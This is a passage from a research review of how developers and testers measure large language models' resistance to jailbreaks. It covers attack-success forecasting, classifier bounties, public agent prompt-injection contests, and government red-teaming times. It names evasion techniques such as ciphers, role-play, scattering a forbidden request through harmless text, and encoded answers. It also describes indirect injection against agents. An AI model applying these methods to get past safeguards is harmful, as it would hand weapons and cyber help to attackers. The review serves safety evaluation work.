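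Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

S ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In practice they mostly use a simpler version. If S(n) is the share that yielded within n attempts, then

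S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

For instance, if attacks have succeeded on 40 per cent of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast is 70 per cent after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N. The naive method does badly because it gives no chance of success to a request that failed in all 100 attempts. In one case, 92.6 per cent of requests had succeeded at least once after 1,000 attempts. The naive forecast was 77.2 per cent and the Beta forecast was 89.4 per cent.

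The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations did worse than a trained attacking model on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer that compares attacks using one attempt each could therefore spend its time defending against the less dangerous one.

Researchers still disagree about what happens further along the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a formula for the share of requests that haven't yielded after k attempts, when k is large:

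1 − S ≈ C × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

If the model almost never complies with some requests, μ is zero and the formula is a power law. If each attempt has an appreciable chance of success even on the request the model refuses most reliably, μ is positive and the exponential term dominates. In the experiments, optimised jailbreak text moved a small Llama model's results towards the exponential pattern. An attacker with a better technique may therefore start with a higher success rate and also gain more from each extra attempt.

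In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no clean power law, and that the switch to exponential growth may arise because test sets are finite. Any list of a few hundred requests has a hardest one, and once the attacker has made enough attempts to have a real chance of succeeding on it, the remaining failures disappear quickly. In Biroli's model, the exponent rises slowly with N. If this is right, a straight line fitted to a small test will underestimate success at large N, which agrees with the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues reported for the more vulnerable models.

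Biroli's own forecasts extrapolate from 100 altered versions of each request to 10,000, on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. This is a longer range than the other forecasts cover, but most of the fits used 300 replies to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 replies per request. That is three times as many as the forecast attack would need. Developers could learn something about the shape of the curve this way, but they wouldn't necessarily save any testing.

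None of these forecasts is much use when a test produces no successes. If S is zero, −log S is infinite and no line can be fitted. The Beta method has the same difficulty, because the best-fitting distribution gives every request a success probability of zero. The tester can then use only the rule of three, unless the failed attempts provide more information than the fact that they failed.

### Extrapolating from the failures

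A jailbreak that fails today may have had one chance in a million of working or one in fifty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each test query and use the highest values to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be. Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample:

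1. For each query, measure p, the probability that the model produces the forbidden output.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line follows if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extremes tend towards under fairly general conditions. The line implies that −log p for the worst of n queries falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−8) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast assumes it will do so again with each tenfold increase in queries. That gives 10^(−4.5), or about one in 32,000, for 10,000 queries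 and about one in 2,400 for 100,000.

When each of n queries produces one answer, the chance of at least one forbidden output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. It can be high even though no single query is likely to work.

In the main experiments, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error across all the settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler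 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also used 1,000 queries to forecast the aggregate risk from as many as 500,000, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

These errors are much larger than those of Feng and colleagues, but the task is harder. Feng and colleagues forecast an average over many requests after some have succeeded, while Jones and colleagues forecast the single worst case, often from tests with no failures. An error of a factor of 20 would make a forecast useless for predicting the number of jailbreaks in the first week, but the forecast could still help a developer distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

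The method is also harder to apply to real attacks. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model, but a real attacker would accept any useful answer. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and checking for a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. But with 100 samples per query, a success rate of one in 10,000 will usually show up as zero, so measuring rare successes this way takes far more samples.

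### When the attempts change

All these calculations assume that the public will try the same kinds of attack as the testers, in the same proportions, only more often. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the change in scale, and that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Feng and colleagues warn that their estimates may no longer hold if the set of requests changes. Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step, because their attempts are not independent.

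At launch, this assumption fails in several ways. Attackers revise a prompt after each refusal and copy prompts that have worked for others, and some use techniques no tester thought of. They also reuse jailbreaks from other models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak that is strong on one model is more likely to work on another if the two models represent ordinary text in similar ways. Many of the attempts on launch day may therefore come from people who have already selected their best prompts on other models. Account bans and repairs, however, make later attempts less likely to succeed than the tests imply.

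A bigger test doesn't solve this problem if it uses the same techniques, because it lowers the bound without accounting for new ones. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 attempts with familiar techniques and none succeeds, which gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the success rate. After release, 5 per cent of the public's attempts use a new technique that works one time in twenty. The overall success rate is then 25 in 10,000, more than eight times the bound. If the developer had made a million attempts with the familiar techniques and all had failed, the bound would have been 3 in a million, and the actual rate would have been more than 800 times higher.

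Drug regulators face a similar difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use the rule of three for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, and they advise against calculating the frequency of these effects from reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. Public reports of jailbreaks are also a poor basis for estimating frequency, because few people report failed attempts and nobody outside the developer knows how many attempts there were. The difficulty is greater for jailbreaks because some users, unlike patients, seek them deliberately and tell each other how to produce them.

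Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using the queries that people send. A developer could track the highest probability of a forbidden answer among these queries and estimate how much longer the model can run before it produces one. This would reduce the mismatch between test and use, because the data would come from real attackers. The forecast would still give little warning of a new technique that works on the first day.

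## Paid bounties and public challenges against classifier-guarded models

A developer that can't forecast new jailbreak techniques can pay outsiders to look for them. Anthropic has done this several times since 2024 to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has published results for several versions, so readers can compare how well the same kind of defence worked against different groups of attackers.

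### How the classifiers learn

The constitution lists, in ordinary English, the kinds of content to block and to allow. In Anthropic's chemical weapons example, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a language model write further attacks. It also adds harmless questions from contractors so that the classifiers learn what not to block.

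The first version had two classifiers, one that read the user's request and one that read the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. The user had already seen everything up to that point, so the classifier had to recognise harmful answers early. Anthropic therefore penalised wrong estimates at every token during training. As training went on, it gradually shifted to scoring the highest estimate so far, because a single high estimate stops the answer in use.

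In Anthropic's automated test, classifiers of this kind cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The jailbreaks targeted ten questions about chemical weapons and combined published jailbreaks, tricks found by Anthropic staff and ways of disguising text. Anthropic kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which partly explains why so many worked on the unguarded Claude.

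The paper reports that these rates come from 5,681 held-out attempts, built with techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training examples. This is a harder test than one made of familiar attacks. However, Anthropic chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset, within a limit on false alarms. If that dataset included the held-out prompts, the 4.4 per cent is a little too low.

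Attacks written by people succeeded at very different rates. Anthropic ran a random tenth of the queries from its first bounty against several systems. A model with ordinary refusal training gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent, and adding both classifiers reduced this to 0.5 per cent. Even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent, probably because participants had reworded their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained what they wanted. The two tests used different questions and grading, but the gap between 86 and 14 per cent for models without classifiers shows how much a success rate depends on who writes the attacks.

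### The invited bounty

Anthropic ran its first bounty on a prototype of the classifiers through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with people who look for security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, selecting them mostly by having a Claude model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of those queries.

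Anthropic's usual figure of "more than 3,000 hours" is the cautious end of its estimate. Anthropic calculated the hours from usage logs and calibrated them against a survey of 69 participants, which gave a central estimate of 4,720 hours and a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have exaggerated their hours in the survey, which would make the true figure lower.

Participants received the ten forbidden questions and a description of the system. To earn the full $15,000, a participant needed a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. An automated grader judged this by comparing each answer with a list of key points. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

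None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six and would count as universal under the majority rule in Anthropic's safeguards plan. The finding that no jailbreak was universal holds up better when answers must be as detailed as the helpful-only model's. By that standard, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

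Anthropic also argues that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked. Participants replaced dangerous terms in the questions with vague, harmless ones, or got the model to write answers long enough to mention many of the grader's key points. The bounty paid people for satisfying the grader, and they found this easier than obtaining dangerous help. If Anthropic is right, the half-detail scores overstate how much the jailbreaks achieved.

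The choice of questions mattered too. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. Participants might well have found a universal jailbreak in the same system if the bounty had used ten questions like the easiest one.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count it because the classifier had worked. That's reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker using a product with the same error would still have received the forbidden text. A developer that wants to know how well its product will resist jailbreaks after release should count these failures too.

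To connect the result to real harm, Anthropic imagined a project with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6 per cent. Partial jailbreaks may therefore be worth little to a novice, but the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker does not try another jailbreak when the first one fails. Anthropic presents it only as an illustration.

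The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic had to make the classifiers much more permissive before it could deploy them. The bounty couldn't show how much this would reduce robustness.

### The public demonstration

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced the bounty results, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports 339 participants, but its chart shows the same number passing the first level, so more people may have tried.

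The four entrants who cleared every level had quite different kinds of success:

- A team of two used a universal jailbreak.
- One participant's technique was on the border of universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and only worked on the last one when the participant supplied parts of the answer.
- The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but with jailbreaks that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

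Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four received something. The most successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. None of these was new, and participants in the first bounty had tried similar methods without finding a universal jailbreak.

The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
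|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later version, apparently the kind that added only 0.38 points to refusals |
| Entry | 405 people chosen from about 800 applicants | Anyone |
| Time | Two months, about 4,720 hours in total | One week, about 3,700 hours in total |
| Task | Ten questions, at half the detail of a helpful-only model | Eight questions, in enough detail for the grader to consider harmful |
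| Feedback | One resubmission after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

The demonstration tested a different system, so it didn't overturn the bounty's finding about the prototype. The announcement reported that an updated version with far fewer refusals had achieved similar robustness on synthetic tests. Readers could reasonably have predicted from those tests that it would resist public attacks about as well as the prototype, but people broke it within a week.

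The lower refusal rate and the grader are both plausible causes of the difference. More effort can't easily explain it, since the public probably spent fewer hours than the bounty hunters. Anthropic points out that someone planning to make a chemical weapon would have no such grader and would have to test the instructions in practice, which is much slower and harder. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have repaired weaknesses and investigated suspicious users. The grader and the unchanged classifiers made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Because so many conditions changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference.

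The grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of all submissions and 10 per cent of those on the fourth level. Anthropic estimates that fixing this would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of all submissions. Anthropic also regraded the two participants who were stuck on the last level, so the refusals probably had little effect on the result.

Later summaries can confuse the two tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty on the first classifiers "in which one universal jailbreak was found". This appears to refer to the demonstration, since the invited bounty found none.

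### The next generation

In May 2025, Anthropic started another invited bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, on updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Later that month it moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The announcement gives no results, but an Anthropic paper from January 2026 reports red-teaming results for four classifier systems. The first also guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its figures may come from the May bounty, though the paper doesn't say so.

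By then, attackers had found two general ways round the original design. They could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in a code that looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Both methods work because the classifiers check inputs and outputs separately. The attacks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32 per cent. The gap between the two worried Anthropic because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

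Anthropic first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This took about 50 per cent more compute to run. Next it put a small classifier that needed little compute in front, so that only suspicious conversations went to the larger one. In the final system, the first screening is done by a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers it uses. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges for refusal.

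Bounty participants attacked all four systems with sets of eight questions. Anthropic counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
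| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours each to find, according to the people who found them. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

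The trend is encouraging, but the evidence for the last step is limited. If the final system were as weak as the last-generation one, 198,000 queries would reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. If it were only as strong as the two-stage system, they would reveal one or none about half the time. Anthropic notes that the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of any system, but the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery even if the systems are equally hard to break.

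Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed participants sample questions with their grading criteria, all of which should help attackers. It also stopped deducting queries from participants' credits. People who don't have to ration their queries may send more of them for each discovery, which would lower the number of discoveries per query even if the system were no stronger.

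Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak in the final system again depends on the definition. The same paper defines one as a strategy that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, so the attack that worked on more than five of the eight qualifies. When Anthropic says that nobody found one, it is using a stricter definition that requires all eight.

According to a footnote about the two-stage system, no bounty participant had found a jailbreak that got it to answer every question about as well as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system seem stronger than it was.

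### Standing programmes

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep bounties open indefinitely, so people can attack a model for as long as it is on the market. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model with the classifiers currently in use, along with a private set of biology questions. Anthropic decides how much to pay for each jailbreak. The confidentiality terms cover the jailbreaks, the questions and the details of the classifiers. The March 2026 description of the programme does not give the number of participants, jailbreaks or payments.

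OpenAI's biology bounties began in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several different prompts. The GPT-5 bounty had the same two prizes, but the jailbreak also had to avoid triggering moderation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), testing began on 16 September, after the model's release.

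The next programme opened on 23 April 2026 and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. The top prize was still $25,000, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required answers to only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, included GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

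No results from any of the OpenAI bounties appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI doubled the reward because nobody had claimed the old one or because it wanted more people to try. The size of a prize shows only what the developer is willing to pay, but an unclaimed prize can be good evidence of robustness. If a developer announced that 200 capable people had spent 5,000 hours trying to win $50,000 and all had failed, the public would learn something about how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak.

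### Contests open to everyone

The largest public contests have tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as email, databases and shopping sites. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes and sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules they were given, across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of behaviour.

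The success rate per attempt was about 3.4 per cent. The paper's headline rate is 12.7 per cent because it counts successes per user session instead. Much of that figure comes from indirect prompt injection, which succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions. Attackers who talked to the agent directly, as a jailbreaker does, succeeded in 5.7 per cent.

After the competition, Zou and colleagues replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. One attack per scenario made the models break the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and ten attacks brought most models close to 100 per cent.

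*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a successor to the first contest that tested only indirect injection and usually required the attacker to hide the harmful action from the user. The prize pool was $40,000, and the 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The similarity to the first contest's 3.4 per cent means little, because the models, scenarios and rules were all different. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

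These rates may overstate the danger from a real attacker, who wouldn't normally see the whole conversation in advance or know exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues describe them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of leveling off. This trend is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who found one good template could adapt it slightly and score repeatedly. For several models, successes began to rise faster partway through, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered effective techniques and were reusing them. The number of distinct weaknesses found might well level off while total successes keep rising.

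A few people accounted for a large share of the damage. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, the largest group contained 63 attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63, and each of the next three groups also came from a single participant. Without that first participant, the contest might have missed its most widely applicable attack.

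Attacks that broke the most robust models were also the most likely to work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of the selected attacks from Qwen3 VL, an easier target, worked on Opus. A developer can therefore learn a lot from contests on its competitors' models if it can see the attacks. Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and only the British and American government institutes received everything.

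Gray Swan has continued the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty on complete agent products. Repeating the contest with new models and scenarios should measure progress better than replaying old attacks, although the changing scenarios make it hard to compare scores between rounds.

### Who stays away, and when the search stops

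A bounty tests a model only against the people who take part. More than half of those Anthropic invited to its first bounty never became active. Screening applicants for ethics is sensible when the questions concern weapons, but it excludes some of the people who might attack the model after release. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, which would put off anyone who prefers to stay anonymous. There appears to be no public data on how many skilled jailbreakers decline to join, but missing even a few could greatly affect the results if discoveries are as concentrated among a few participants as they were in the indirect injection contest.

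Confidentiality terms probably also discourage some people from taking part. If a programme forbids disclosure even after a flaw is fixed, researchers who join can't publish their findings and hobbyists can't take public credit. People who want either can instead wait for the release and post their jailbreak online, where it will look as though the bounty missed something easy. Secrecy keeps working attacks and weapons-related questions out of circulation, but developers could still publish the number of participants, hours and successful reports, as Anthropic did for its first bounty.

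The pay is modest for skilled work. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 per hour of estimated effort and its demonstration about $15, though this varied widely between participants. Someone who expects to earn more from using or selling a jailbreak has little reason to report it. No one knows how often this happens, because withheld jailbreaks of this kind have no public price. An unclaimed reward is probably weaker evidence of robustness against well-funded attackers than against hobbyists, since a government or criminal group could spend far more than $50,000 on a search.

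Rewards also affect when people stop looking. Anthropic paid participants in its first bounty once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and acknowledges that they might have found more powerful attacks if given a reason to continue. In several of its programmes, OpenAI offered the main prize only to the first person to succeed, so a second finder had much less to gain. Under such rules, a single reported jailbreak gives little indication of how many others exist.

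Anthropic has since changed its incentives to keep people searching for better attacks. It adds a bonus for each especially detailed answer, and pays more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answer only a few questions. This directs effort towards the jailbreaks that Anthropic considers most dangerous, but the company learns less about narrow ones, the kind at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute.

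## Tests by government institutes and other independent teams

Unlike a bounty, which relies on whoever signs up, a government institute can assign experienced staff to one model until they break it, and the developer may show them parts of the defence that it hides from customers. Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute does this work, says the team has attacked models from most of the leading developers. By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

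### Hours to break OpenAI's models

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model carried out tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured.

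OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak its private testers had found. But the six-hour figure is for an earlier version of the defences, and OpenAI gives no equivalent figure for the launch version.

The six-hour figure also comes from a single search, and the time a search takes depends on luck. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, one six-hour search is consistent with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours.

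In its tests of GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round up to launch, often within hours. This makes a very long average less plausible, at least for systems of this kind. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't appear to reduce its scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. But blocking more activity doesn't necessarily stop experts, because they look for what the safeguards still miss.

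OpenAI made repairs between rounds, though UK AISI still expected further testing to find more jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't publish the time taken in each round, which would show whether the repairs were helping. A rise from two hours to 20, for example, would mean the system was becoming much harder to break.

### The grey-box objection

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 with grey-box access that no customer has. Its testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the classifiers' labels and the exact wording of the policy that the monitor enforces. OpenAI says that similar access let its private testers probe weak points "far more systematically" than they could have through the product. A real attacker also risks being banned. On this view, a criminal would need far more time than "within hours" suggests.

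Real attackers, though, have more time than an institute's staff, and there are many more of them. Suppose grey-box access makes a tester 20 times faster, so that a six-hour jailbreak would take 120 hours without it. The public spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's demonstration in a single week, about 30 times as long. Most of those people were presumably less skilled than UK AISI's staff, and a thousand people trying for an hour each learn less than one person trying for a thousand hours, unless they share what they find. Even so, only one of them has to succeed. Attackers also improve with practice. Davies says that whenever defences have got better, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expects dedicated adversaries to do the same.

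The objection is probably right about the hours, but the jailbreaks are still real. Grey-box access helps testers find a weakness that is already there, and the finished jailbreak should work just as well for someone who has never seen the monitor's reasoning. The GPT-5.5 result also suggests the access may matter less than expected. OpenAI described the access it gave private testers of GPT-5.6 as unprecedented, so testers of GPT-5.5 probably had less, and UK AISI still needed only six hours.

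To measure how much grey-box access helps, a developer could randomly split equally skilled testers into two groups and have both test the same system. One group would have grey-box access, and the other would use ordinary accounts that the developer could ban as usual. If the chance of success is constant over time, ten successful testers in each group would be enough to estimate the ratio of the groups' average times to success to within a factor of about 2.5.

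The developer would also have to count the universal jailbreaks found after release and estimate from its logs how many hours people spent looking for them. If testers with ordinary accounts needed hundreds of hours and the public found nothing for months, the objection would be largely right. If the testers needed only a day or two, the hours UK AISI reported would be a reasonable guide to the real risk. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

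### From ten minutes to seven hours

The fortyfold increase that Davies described, from 10 minutes to over seven hours of an expert's time, comes from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Part of the increase is due to a difference in the task. An attack that was already public worked on the older system, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it, whereas the expert had to develop a new attack for the newer system. If that attack became public and nobody repaired the weakness, the next person might break the newer system in minutes too.

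Luck could also account for part of the increase, because the comparison uses only one search per system. If both systems took the same time to break on average, and the chance of success were constant over time, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about one of every 43 comparisons. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the true factor could be far from 40.

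There are other reasons to think that the improvement is real. It came after several companies added extra layers of defence, including real-time monitoring and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. Davies also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that more capable models are naturally harder to fool. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that UK AISI attributes most differences in robustness to how much effort companies put into their defences.

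The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies with the model and the type of request. Davies says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The latest models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A single trend for "AI safeguards" can therefore make progress look fast or slow, depending on which models and requests it includes.

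In AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its blog doesn't list a second one. OpenAI's system cards provide some later results:

| System | Domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older unnamed system | Biology | 10 minutes | Used a public attack |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | Needed a new attack |
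| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | Final safeguards unchecked |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round | Grey-box access |

Progress may have continued in 2026 despite the times in this table, because the later tests cover cybersecurity and the testers had probably improved. If experts become twice as fast in a year, a system that takes them seven hours is twice as hard to break as one that took them seven hours the year before. Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric".

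In February 2026, UK AISI also reported that an automated search could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As more of the search becomes automated, expert hours will measure less of the effort, and money may be a better unit.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars and, unlike UK AISI, attacks models through the same paid interface as any other customer. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. The techniques include role-play, disguised text and fixed follow-up messages, and can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

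The test covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each has 72 forbidden requests, half technically detailed and half more general but plainly harmful. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75 per cent) in at least one domain.

Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. The team then tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and ran those that succeeded on at least half on the full set. The first screen should drop few good attacks, since one that works on 75 per cent of requests would fail it only about 3 per cent of the time.

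| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of the first find in a given domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No finds | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No finds | Over $14,200 |

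About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77 per cent of those the experienced red-teamer chose. Someone who knows which techniques tend to work needs to do very little searching. The red-teamer's attacks did best on the same models and domains as the random ones, which suggests that they exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

A new release doesn't always fix the old one's weaknesses. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

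The leaderboard separates weak defences from stronger ones, but it can't rank the strong ones. The test didn't find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had broken an earlier version of its safeguards in six hours. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because these cost much more to run, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They present the test as a minimum standard and say passing it doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

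### How often the judges were wrong

Three automated judges scored every answer on how far it complied with the request, how relevant it was, and how many items it contained from a list of harmful details. An answer had to pass all three to count as a success.

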